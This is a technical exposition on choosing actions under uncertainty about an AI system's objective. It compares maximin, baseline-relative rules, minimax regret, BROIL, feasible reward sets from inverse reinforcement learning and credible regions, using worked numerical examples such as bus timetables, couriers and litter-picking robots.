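Worst-case planning, unlike averaging, is sensitive to the choice of $c_u$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the problem to the way designers encode features. Their rewards are linear, so an action with features $\phi$ (how much grass it crosses, for instance) scores $w\cdot\phi$, and each candidate is a different vector of weights $w$. Subtracting one action's features from those of every action gives that action a score of zero under all candidates, which makes maximin favour it, as in their two-action example. Subtracting another action's features would favour that one in the same way. The zero of a feature is usually an arbitrary result of how somebody encoded it, so what the robot does can depend on an arbitrary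 choice of encoding.

In the bus table, no action beats another under all three candidates, so the system picks whichever one the designer makes the baseline. With C as the baseline, the smallest gain is −4 for S, −2 for B and 0 for C itself, so the system picks C, whereas it picks B if B is the baseline.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that rewards need a reference point, and they tried three before running their main experiment with unexpected lava. One was the robot's initial state, which they scored at zero under every candidate. With that choice, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. Another was the average features that the robot would have collected by following the designer's reward in the training environment, so that the robot falls back on something like its training behaviour. The third subtracts a quantity that depends on all the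 trajectories $\xi$ open to the robot:

$$c_w=\log\int e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi$$

This is a smoothed version of the best attainable score. For a finite number $N$ of trajectories, with a sum in place of the integral, it lies between the best score and the best score plus $\log N$, so the third option is closely related to minimax regret.

The training average did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, because even with lava present, the robot could usually find a route much like those available in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. On a map with no such route, the robot would be comparing its options with something it could not do.

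The same preliminary test varied how much freedom the worst case has. The robot can look for the single candidate that makes a whole trajectory look worst, or it can take the worst candidate separately at every step:

$$\max_\xi\ \sum_{s\in\xi}\ \min_w\ w\cdot\phi(s)$$

The step-by-step version is more pessimistic than the whole-trajectory version, since it never gives a trajectory a higher score. It was also substantially more reliable. The likely reason, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that the robot had only a limited sample of candidate rewards. For the whole-trajectory version to penalize a trajectory properly, a single sampled reward has to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once. The step-by-step version can combine the pessimism of several rewards, which partly made up for the sparse sample.

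### Maximin against a demonstrator

When a system learns from a person's demonstrations, the person is an obvious baseline. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated such learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, restate a later version that Syed and Schapire developed with Michael Bowling. The learner knows which features matter and that more of each is better, but not how much each one counts. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the (discounted) amount of each feature that policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $\mu_E$ the amounts that the demonstrator collects. The learner solves

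$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w}\ w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big)$$

where the weights $w$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, so the learner maximizes its smallest gain over the features. Copying the demonstrator guarantees a gain of 0, which means that the optimal guarantee is never negative. If some policy collects more of every feature than the demonstrator does, the learner will outperform the demonstrator whatever the right weights are.

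The improvement depends on knowing the signs. Brown and colleagues wanted a version for features that might be good or bad, so they allowed negative weights and required only that the absolute values add up to at most 1. The adversary's best reply then costs the learner

$$\max_k\ \big|\mu_k(\pi)-\mu_{E,k}\big|$$

the largest difference from the demonstrator on any feature, in either direction. This set contains the opposite of each of its members, so no policy can guarantee a gain, and the best available guarantee comes from matching the demonstrator as exactly as possible. The rule is the same in both versions, but the larger set turns a learner that could surpass the demonstrator into an imitator.

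Brown and colleagues raise two more objections to the original method. The first is that it needs very accurate estimates of $\mu_E$, and hence many demonstrations. The second is that the adversary may choose a reward that clearly contradicts what the demonstrator did, because the method does not account for how likely each reward is.

### Absolute scores against gains over the demonstrator

Their own method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over reward functions, represented by a sample. It replaces the single worst case with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst part of the distribution. With 2,000 equally likely sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.95$, that is the average over the 100 rewards under which the policy does worst. BROIL then maximizes a mixture of the mean and this tail average:

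$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here $\psi$ can be the policy's total reward or its gain over the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues call the second option "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than with the best policy, and higher values are better. At $\lambda=1$ the two options give the same policy, because subtracting the demonstrator's reward changes every policy's average by the same amount. At $\lambda=0$ the objective depends only on the tail of the distribution of $\psi$.

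They compared the two on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown reward and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration suggested that red cells were worse than white ones and that leaving the grid was good, but it gave no information about the top right of the grid, from which the shortest way out crosses red cells. With 2,000 sampled rewards, $\alpha=0.95$ and $\lambda=0$, the policy based on total reward took a shortcut through a red cell, while the one based on gains over the demonstrator avoided red cells altogether. As $\lambda$ rose, the second policy also began to cut through red cells.

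For example, suppose the long route crosses six white cells and the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell.

| Route | White costs 5, red costs 6 | White costs 1, red costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long way | −30 | −6 |
| Shortcut | −16 | −12 |

Maximin value picks the shortcut, because a long walk over heavily penalized white cells is the worst possible outcome. Suppose that the demonstrator, starting elsewhere, also crossed six white cells. Compared with the demonstrator, the long way gains 0 under both candidates, while the shortcut gains 14 under one and loses 6 under the other. The baseline-relative rule therefore picks the long way. Minimax regret picks the shortcut, as maximin value does, because the shortcut's maximum regret is 6 and the long way's is 14.

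Both forms of BROIL clearly outperformed two earlier methods in this test, one of them the demonstrator game, but the comparison is of limited value. Brown and colleagues used the version of that game with unknown signs, which can only imitate the demonstrator, and it produced a highly random policy that sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. They also evaluated all the policies under the posterior that BROIL had optimized for.

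In another BROIL example, which has no demonstrator, caution leads to action. A factory can replace worn machine parts at a known typical cost or leave them, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. Never replacing parts is cheapest on average, and BROIL chooses this policy at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=0.99$, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones.

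That result would reverse if the designer scored policies by their gain over never replacing anything. No policy has a positive average gain over that baseline, and a tail average can't exceed the overall average. Never replacing has a gain of 0 under every sampled reward, so it would be optimal at every $\lambda$. A cautious factory would therefore switch from maintaining its machines to never replacing them, even with the same candidates, probabilities and degree of risk aversion.

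Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movements and found a similar effect in a simulated litter-picking robot. The robot had to infer its reward from three comparisons between demonstrations, in which staying inside a white area was correlated with good behaviour but was not the goal. A robot that maximized the average reward collected 1.6 pieces of litter per episode, because being in the white area earned about as much average reward as picking up litter. Many of the sampled reward functions, though, gave no reward for being in the white area or penalized it. With some weight on the tail ($\lambda=0.8$, the best of the values tried), the robot collected 8.4 pieces and strayed less often into the surrounding forbidden zone.

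Their results also show that training, and not just the set or the rule, can cause poor performance. In a navigation task, the policy trained at $\lambda=0$ had both a lower average reward and a lower tail average than the one trained at $\lambda=0.2$. A correct solution at $\lambda=0$ maximizes the tail average by definition, so the shortfall must come from the training, which Javed and colleagues found to be unstable when nearly all the weight is on the tail.

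### Worst-case plans against regret-minimizing plans

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, among others, applied minimax regret to planning problems in which only the rewards are uncertain. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) also treats the effects of actions as uncertain, so each candidate is a complete model of the task. It compares plans that minimize the largest regret with "robust" plans, which minimize the worst-case expected cost.

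They tested the planners on three problems. The first was a week of medical treatment, with 20 levels of health, three possible treatments and 15 models of how a patient might respond. They generated 250 random versions of this problem. In the second, a rescuer crossed a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles were. In the third, an underwater glider had to reach a goal in the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day. The currents came from real forecasts, a different one for each of 12 hours. The regret planner generally had a significantly lower maximum regret than the robust one.

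Measuring plans by regret favours the regret planner. A robust plan is chosen to minimize worst-case cost, so comparing the two by regret shows that the rules lead to different plans but not which plan is better. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains why the difference matters. A robust plan only has to do well in the worst model, but a plan with low maximum regret has to be close to optimal in all of them. If one type of patient does badly on every treatment, the robust plan is tailored to that type, even if the choice of treatment hardly matters for them and matters a great deal for everyone else. The noise objective $u_2$ has the same effect on the bus timetable.

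Some of the robust plan's caution comes from the standard way of computing it, which lets the adversary switch models after every action, so that a patient can respond like one type on Monday and like another on Tuesday. Rigter and colleagues limited this by making the adversary keep one model for $n$ steps at a time. In the medical problem, going from one step to three lowered the regret planner's average score from about 0.60 to 0.50, where 1 is the maximum regret of the worst method on each problem, but the computation took about 15 times as long. Keeping the model fixed for longer therefore gives the regret planner an advantage over the robust plan that doesn't come from minimizing regret.

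The paper claimed that the method finds the exact minimum when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. Rigter withdraws that claim in the thesis and describes the method as an approximation. The measured differences are still valid, but an exact method might achieve even lower regret.

### Objections to regret

Minimax regret solves the zero-point problem, because adding 200 to every score under one candidate also adds 200 to the best score, so the regrets don't change. One of its weaknesses is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third that the system would never take. Suppose the bus table also had an option D that scored −20, 3 and −20, perhaps by cancelling most of the buses. The best score under $u_2$ would rise from −5 to 3, which would raise the largest regret of B from 2 to 10. The largest regret of C would stay at 9. The system would then prefer C to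 B, even though D has a regret of 30 and the scores of B and C are the same as before.

This matters in practice when the set contains a candidate and its opposite. Suppose a system can change some quantity $v$ by any amount from −2 to 10 and has no idea whether more of $v$ is good or bad. A change of $x$ has a regret of $10-x$ if more is good and $2+x$ if more is bad. The larger of the two is smallest at $x=4$, so the system raises $v$ by 4. If it later becomes able to raise $v$ by up to 30, it will raise it by 14. A baseline-relative system would leave $v$ alone in both cases. Minimax regret therefore has a serious defect for an AI whose abilities keep growing, because the AI's intervention grows with them even though it has no evidence that more of $v$ is good.

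A defender of regret can reply that the options do matter to the question. Regret measures what the system loses by not knowing the objective, and the loss is larger when a better-informed system could have done more. This is convincing for options that people would actually want to use, but less so for D. A designer can also limit the comparison to a class $K$ of reference policies, setting

$$c_u=\max_{\pi'\in K}u(\pi')$$

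This rule is the baseline-relative rule if $K$ contains only the status quo, and minimax regret if $K$ contains every policy. In the original bus table, the system picks S when $K$ contains only S, C when $K$ contains S and C, and B when $K$ contains all three. Adding new options outside $K$ doesn't change the comparison between the old ones, but the designer has to decide what belongs in $K$.

Minimizing the largest regret can also lead a system to accept a large loss. Suppose an action scores 100 under one candidate and −60 under another, while the status quo scores 0 under both. The action's largest regret is 60 and the status quo's is 100, so the system acts. If −60 stands for something irreversible, many people would rather forgo the 100. One answer is that a loss worse than missing the gain should score below −100, in which case the regret rule would choose the status quo. A designer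 who doesn't trust the numbers that far can combine the rules by minimizing the largest regret only among policies that lose no more than a fixed amount against the status quo. In the bus table, a fair coin toss between B and C has no expected loss against S under any candidate, and its largest expected regret is 4.5, compared with 10 for S.

A large loss should not count against the regret rule when it is unavoidable. If $u_2$ scored all three timetables 1,000 points lower, the agency would face a disaster under $u_2$ whichever timetable it chose, but the regret rule would still base the choice on what the agency can affect.

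The answer about getting the numbers right assumes that scores under different candidates share a scale, and often they don't. Multiplying every $u_2$ score by 10 leaves the preferences under $u_2$ unchanged, but it raises B's largest regret from 2 to 20, and the system switches to C, as it would for any factor above 4.5. The baseline-relative rule is less sensitive to scale. It chooses inaction unless some policy or lottery gains under every candidate, and rescaling a candidate cannot turn a gain into a loss. If it acts, the scale can still affect which action it takes.

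Designers can standardize the scales. Brown and colleagues give every vector of reward weights the same length, because scaling a reward does not change which policy is best for it. Turner's proportional regret instead divides each regret by the difference between the best and worst attainable scores. In the bus table, this makes all three actions equally bad, because each is the worst option under some candidate. Choosing between B and C by coin flip halves the largest proportional regret, but only by treating the 2 points at stake under $u_2$ as equal in importance to the 10 under $u_1$. The division also makes the result depend on the worst available option as well as the best. If the 2 points are minor, the designer needs a reason from outside the formula to give them less weight.

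## Sets inferred from behaviour: every reward that would explain what a person did

All these rules take the candidate set as given. One way to build it without writing the candidates by hand is to watch someone do the task and keep every reward function that would explain their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour in this way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. They treated the set's size as a defect and suggested ways to pick one member, such as the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead studied the whole set, which they call the feasible reward set.

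### The formula

Let $\pi_E$ be the policy of the person observed, whom this literature calls the expert, and let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r$ is feasible exactly when there are numbers $V(s)$ and $\zeta(s,a)\ge 0$ such that

$$r(s,a)=-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0]+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for actions the expert never takes in that state and 0 for the others, so the first term penalizes the actions she avoids. The penalty can be any size, including zero.

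The rest is a shaping term. $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from state $s$ onwards. An action that leads to a good state needs less immediate reward to be worth $V(s)$ in total, and the shaping term adjusts for this. By itself, it would make all actions in a state equally good. With the penalties included, the expert's actions are worth $V(s)$ and the others $V(s)-\zeta(s,a)$, so she cannot gain by switching.

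Suppose the owner of the study finds one loose sheet, which she can bin or keep, and she bins it. The choice has no later consequences, so the formula reduces to $r(\text{bin})=V$ and $r(\text{keep})=V-\zeta$. Since $V$ can be any number and $\zeta$ any nonnegative number, the feasible set is the half-plane $r(\text{bin})\ge r(\text{keep})$. It contains a reward of 10 for binning and −100 for keeping, a reward of 10 for binning and 9.99 for keeping, and the reward that is zero everywhere, under which both actions are equally good.

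The half-plane is what remains when the robot already knows her policy exactly, so watching her bin a thousand identical sheets wouldn't shrink it. The same is true of larger problems. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a reward function consists of $SA$ numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the formula leaves $S$ free values of $V$ and $S(A-1)$ free penalties, or $SA$ numbers in total. Knowing the expert's policy exactly therefore constrains the reward with inequalities but doesn't determine it. As Metelli and colleagues put it, seeing an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are.

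### Why imitation is safe at home

A set this large might seem certain to paralyse a worst-case optimizer, but in the environment where the expert acted it doesn't have to. Let $\mathcal R$ be the feasible set and $r(\pi)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. By definition, $r(\pi)\le r(\pi_E)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every $r$ in $\mathcal R$. Subtracting any number $c_r$ from both sides and taking the lowest value over the set gives

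$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,[r(\pi)-c_r]\ \le\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\,[r(\pi_E)-c_r]$$

so no policy has a better worst case than the expert's. Because $c_r$ can be anything, this holds for maximin value, minimax regret and every choice of baseline. If the expert really was optimal, the right reward is in the set and an optimizer that imitates her forgoes nothing. The set can contain both $v$ and $-v$, the pair that leads to shutdown, only if every policy earns the same amount of $v$, in which case the choice doesn't matter.

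Some decision rules allow the optimizer to imitate the person but don't require it. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the feasible set for the loose sheet includes a reward of −1 for both actions. Binning and keeping then have the same worst score, so maximin value ranks them equally. If the status quo scores zero, the all-zero reward means no policy can guarantee a gain, so shutting down ties with imitation. Minimax regret favours binning, which has zero regret under every reward in the set, while keeping has a regret of up to 2.

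### Where the candidates start to disagree

The optimizer becomes conservative when it uses the set in a different place from where the behaviour was observed. Suppose a delivery robot has watched a courier who always crosses the river by the bridge instead of wading through the ford. In her town, the bridge takes 10 minutes and the ford takes 15. Two candidate rewards explain this choice, and each gives 20 points for a delivery. "Speed" subtracts a point for each minute, and "dry" subtracts 50 points if the parcel gets wet. The robot then moves to a town where the bridge takes 35 minutes and the ford takes 5.

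| Option | Old town, "speed" | Old town, "dry" | New town, "speed" | New town, "dry" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 10 | 20 | −15 | 20 |
| Ford | 5 | −30 | 15 | −30 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the old town the bridge is best under both candidates. In the new town the best route depends on the candidate, and both routes have a negative worst case, so the maximin robot stays at the depot. A lottery over the routes doesn't help. If the candidates are weighted 60% "speed" and 40% "dry", the bridge averages −1 and the ford −3, so any mix of the two scores below zero under at least one candidate. A robot using minimax regret also stays at the depot if it has to pick a single option, because staying has a largest regret of 20, compared with 30 for the bridge and 50 for the ford. Copying the courier is no longer safe either, because nobody knows which route she would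 take here.

Metelli and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one, given what the expert would do there. The proof above then applies if we replace the policy she demonstrated with the one she would follow in the new environment. They consider the assumption unavoidable when the only evidence is her behaviour in one environment, but it removes the disagreement that a cautious system is meant to handle.

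A designer could also optimize a single reward in the new town. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that one choice of reward, which may even lie outside the feasible set, does better than an arbitrary member of the set.

### More environments and weaker experts

Watching the courier in the second town would rule out "speed" if she takes the bridge there and "dry" if she takes the ford. Each new environment adds inequalities that a reward must satisfy, but the all-zero reward satisfies all of them because every policy is optimal under it.

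An expert who is slightly random can reveal more about their reward than a perfect one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider experts who favour better actions but don't always take them, much as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. How often such an expert chooses each action indicates how much better one action is than another. Demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover the expert's reward up to a constant. The all-zero reward is ruled out because an expert with that reward would choose completely at random.

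Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add weaker experts to an optimal one. The designer knows an upper bound $\xi$ on how much worse each of them does than the optimal expert. In a single choice between two actions, if the optimal expert takes the first and the weaker one takes the second, the half-plane shrinks to a strip:

$$0\le r(a_1)-r(a_2)\le \xi$$

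The weaker expert's behaviour thus limits the penalty $\zeta$, which the optimal expert's behaviour left unlimited. The limit is tightest for actions that the weaker expert takes often and the optimal one never takes. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no further limit.

Suppose a second courier in the old town wades through the ford, and the robot is told that this scores at most 10 points below the best route. Wading loses 5 points under "speed" and 50 under "dry", so the robot rules out "dry" and takes the ford in the new town. If the 10-point limit is wrong and the customers do mind wet parcels, the robot has ruled out the right objective and will wade without guarding against that mistake. Poiani and colleagues also show that getting a smaller set takes more data, because the robot needs extra demonstrations from each weaker expert, and many more if some of the actions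 are rare.

### Limited data

A real system has to estimate both the expert's policy and how the environment works. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives an example in which a human prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. An agent that doesn't know how hard the treasure is to reach would conclude that the human prefers carrots.

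Lindner and colleagues ask that every possible true reward be close to one in the estimated set, which they compare to recall, and that every reward in the set be close to a possible true one, which they compare to precision. A worst-case guarantee depends on recall. If precision is poor, the set includes rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour, and these can make the system needlessly conservative.

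Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much data this takes for tasks with $H$ steps. To estimate the set to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right)$$

and sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The requirement grows with the square of the number of states.

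They also found that common simplifying restrictions on the reward can make the set very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, and the expert picks an action that leads to state X with a probability just above one half, and otherwise to Y, over one that gives an even chance of each. Her choice implies that X is at least as good as Y. If the robot's estimate of the probability is just below one half, it draws the opposite conclusion. If the true reward is 1 for X and −1 for Y, the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0, and this gap doesn't shrink as the estimate gets closer to one half. Without such restrictions, small errors move the set only a little.

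When the data are fixed and don't cover the whole environment, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) bounds the feasible set with a subset and a superset. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee needs the superset, so gaps in the data make the system more cautious.

### From membership to degrees of fit

A feasible set is hard to learn in large environments even if the rewards have a very simple structure. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove this with a one-step problem. In every state the expert chooses between action 1, which earns the same unknown amount $\theta$ everywhere, and action 2, which earns nothing. If she takes action 1 in all states, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if she takes action 2 in even one state, $\theta$ must be 0. An observer who has missed a single state can't tell which set is right. Any reliable method may therefore have to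 see her act in every state at least once, which is impossible when there is a continuum of states, as there is for a car on a real road.

Membership is also all or nothing. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, somebody chooses a muffin over cake and soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Both are outside the feasible set, because both make cake the best choice, but the first is nearly right about the muffin. They propose to measure the misfit instead:

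$$C(r)=\max_\pi r(\pi)-r(\pi_E)$$

The misfit is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. The designer chooses a threshold $\Delta$, and an algorithm takes one reward function at a time and checks whether its misfit is within the threshold. At $\Delta=0$ the accepted rewards are exactly the feasible set, and raising $\Delta$ enlarges the accepted set. In environments with a suitable linear structure, the amount of data needed now depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

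The misfit $C(r)$ equals the regret of imitating the expert. Under every accepted reward, imitation in the original environment therefore falls at most $\Delta$ short of the best policy for that reward, so a weaker form of the imitation result still holds.

However, any reward function passes the threshold test if it is scaled down far enough, because small rewards can only produce small shortfalls. The accepted set therefore contains scaled-down copies of every $v$ and $-v$. If the status quo scores zero, shutting down then beats imitation by at most $\Delta$ instead of only tying with it. Giving all candidates a common scale, as Brown and colleagues do with their reward weights, excludes these copies.

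### No optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert altogether. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far short of optimal they fall, and the candidate set contains the rewards that respect all the bounds at once:

$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r:\ \max_\pi r(\pi)-r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k\Big\}$$

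Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. To measure what remains, Kim and colleagues take the truly optimal policy, which nobody demonstrated, and calculate its shortfall under the least favourable reward in the set. If the shortfall is zero, that policy is optimal under every candidate, and the earlier proof applies to it. A worst-case optimizer could then follow a policy better than any it had seen. They show that the shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. It can also be small when all the demonstrators are poor, provided that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound rules it out.

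In one experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one shortcut. Kim and colleagues selected one reward from the set and measured how far the optimal policy fell short under it. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. A standard method, which tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

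They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results concern one well-chosen reward, not the worst case over the set. A constant reward satisfies every bound, so it is always in the set. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor, but a worst-case optimizer would still have the constant reward among its candidates. The bounds are a bigger problem. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while performance holds up. That may work well for training, but bounds chosen this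 way no longer guarantee that the right reward is in the set.

### Preferences or mistakes

Every set so far relies on an assumption about how competent the person is, and people make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A system that assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that they cared about the digits, and its feasible set would exclude the right reward.

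*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour can't provide enough information to infer a person's mistakes along with their preferences. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $P$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $P(R)$. Any reward fits any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. If nothing restricts the planner, the candidate set therefore contains every reward $v$ and its negative $-v$. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can account for whatever they do there.

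Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that it doesn't solve the problem. Define the reversed planner by $(-P)(R)=P(-R)$. Then

$$(-P)(-R)=P(R)$$

so a person who pursues $R$ with ordinary human competence behaves exactly like one who pursues the opposite and gets everything backwards. Describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs. Some absurd pairs are also among the simplest of all, such as a perfectly rational person who wants nothing except to do whatever they in fact do. A sensible account would have to specify, for instance, why the irrelevant digits affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such an account is always longer.

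Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the sensible pair of planner and reward would be the shortest. But a designer who chose the language for that reason would be assuming the answer in advance. A more serious objection is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a few might be enough. They consider one method promising, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person.

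The bounds of Poiani, Kim and their colleagues are normative assumptions too. Even a very loose bound keeps $R$ and $-R$ from both staying in the set. By the mirror argument behind Turner's theorem, it is enough to assume that the person does better than halfway between the worst and the best attainable result. This assumption also keeps the right reward in the set despite many mistakes that would exclude it if the designer assumed perfect behaviour.

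The halfway assumption still fails for tasks that people find very hard. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program loses every game, which is the worst possible result for someone trying to win and the best for someone trying to lose. The assumption would therefore rule out that the beginner wanted to win, while keeping the possibility that they wanted to lose. Anyone who knows how hard chess is would avoid this mistake, but the moves alone don't show whether the beginner was trying to win.

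## Credible regions: sets chosen by probability

A worst-case optimizer treats every reward in a feasible set equally, so a far-fetched candidate restricts it as much as a likely one. A system with a posterior can instead leave out the least likely candidates. It adds objectives from most to least probable until the set holds a chosen share of the probability, say 95%. Statisticians call this set a credible region, and the system then applies maximin to it.

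In the robot's desk example, the posterior gives "clear" 99% and "keep" 1%. A 95% region contains only "clear", so the robot bins the papers, but a 99.5% region contains both, so it stacks them. The share therefore controls how pessimistic the system is. With a share near zero, the system plans for its single most probable objective, and at 100% it plans for the worst objective it considers possible. This partly answers Harsanyi's complaint about remote contingencies, because a candidate with a probability of one in a billion has no influence until the designer sets the share very close to 100%.

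But the cut-off does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. A robot that averages over the candidates would stack the papers if losing the notes were bad enough, while a robot that uses a 95% region bins them no matter how bad the loss would be.

The region also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose "clear" is split into 990 trivially different variants, each with a probability of 0.1%, while "keep" remains a single candidate at 1%. "Keep" is now the most probable candidate, so every region includes it and the robot stacks the papers, whatever total probability the region must contain. Similarly, in a continuous set, rescaling the weights unevenly can change which objectives have the highest probability density.

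### From a posterior to a safety margin

When rewards are linear, a credible region gives a simple rule for when to act. Let $w$ be a vector of reward weights and let $x$ be the change that a policy makes to the features, compared with the status quo. The policy's gain is $w\cdot x$, and the status quo scores zero under every candidate (a choice of baseline that itself favours inaction). Suppose the posterior over $w$ is normal with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The most probable weights then form an ellipsoid:

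$$\{\,w:\ (w-m)^\top S^{-1}(w-m)\le k^2\,\}$$

For a 95% region with $d$ uncertain features, $k^2$ is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.

To find the worst case of a change $x$, write $w=m+S^{1/2}u$, where $u$ is a vector of length at most $k$. The gain is then $m\cdot x+u\cdot S^{1/2}x$. It is lowest when $u$ has length $k$ and points directly away from $S^{1/2}x$, which gives

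$$\min_w\ w\cdot x\;=\;m\cdot x-k\sqrt{x^\top S\,x}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the gain. The system therefore acts only if some available change has an expected gain more than $k$ times the standard deviation.

If the designer had only one fixed action in mind and wanted to be 95% sure that it does no harm, a ratio of 1.645 would be enough, however many features there were. The credible region demands much more:

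| Uncertain features | Required ratio $k$ | Chance that an action with exactly this ratio does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.28 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 11.15 | less than 1 in $10^{28}$ |

An action with an expected gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a 2.3% chance of doing harm. With one uncertain feature, its worst case is +0.2, so the system acts, but with ten, its worst case is −11.4, so the system does nothing.

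When a designer adds features to the description of the world, the system becomes more reluctant to take even actions that don't affect those features. In ten dimensions, a typical draw from the posterior lies about $\sqrt{10}$ standard deviations from the mean, so a region that holds 95% of the draws has to extend further than that. The region is an ellipsoid, so it extends the same number of standard deviations in every direction, including the direction of the one feature the action affects.

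More evidence can make up for this, but much more may be needed. If the covariance is inversely proportional to the amount of data and the mean stays fixed, an action that just passes the test at 1.645 needs about seven times as much data to pass with ten features, and 46 times as much with 100.

When the system acts under this rule, it also goes as far as its options allow. Doubling $x$ doubles both the expected gain and the standard deviation, so if a change passes the test, a larger change in the same direction has an even better worst case.

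### A region is larger than the guarantee requires

A 95% region is too large for a single decision because it bounds the scores of every policy at once. Let $q$ be the highest score that a given policy has a 95% chance of reaching. Any set that holds 95% of the probability must contain an objective under which the policy scores $q$ or less, since otherwise the policy would have a 95% chance of scoring above $q$. So no 95% region gives the policy a worst case better than $q$. The set of all objectives under which the policy scores at least $q$ gives a worst case of exactly $q$, but that set is different for each policy. A single region used for all policies usually gives a worst case below $q$.

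Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how much smaller a common set can be. He requires that any decision acceptable under every member of the set have a 95% posterior probability of being acceptable in fact. When acceptability depends linearly on the unknown quantities, as a policy's gain does on the reward weights, the smallest convex set that meets this requirement approaches the ellipsoid with $k=1.645$ as the data accumulate. A credible region is larger than this set in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. At 95%, the factor is 2.6 for ten features and 3.4 for 20.

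With ten features, the smaller ellipsoid holds only about 1.2% of the posterior probability, so the right objective is almost certainly outside it. The guarantee still holds because an objective can lie outside the ellipsoid in any of ten dimensions, and most of those outside are no worse for the chosen action than the worst one inside.

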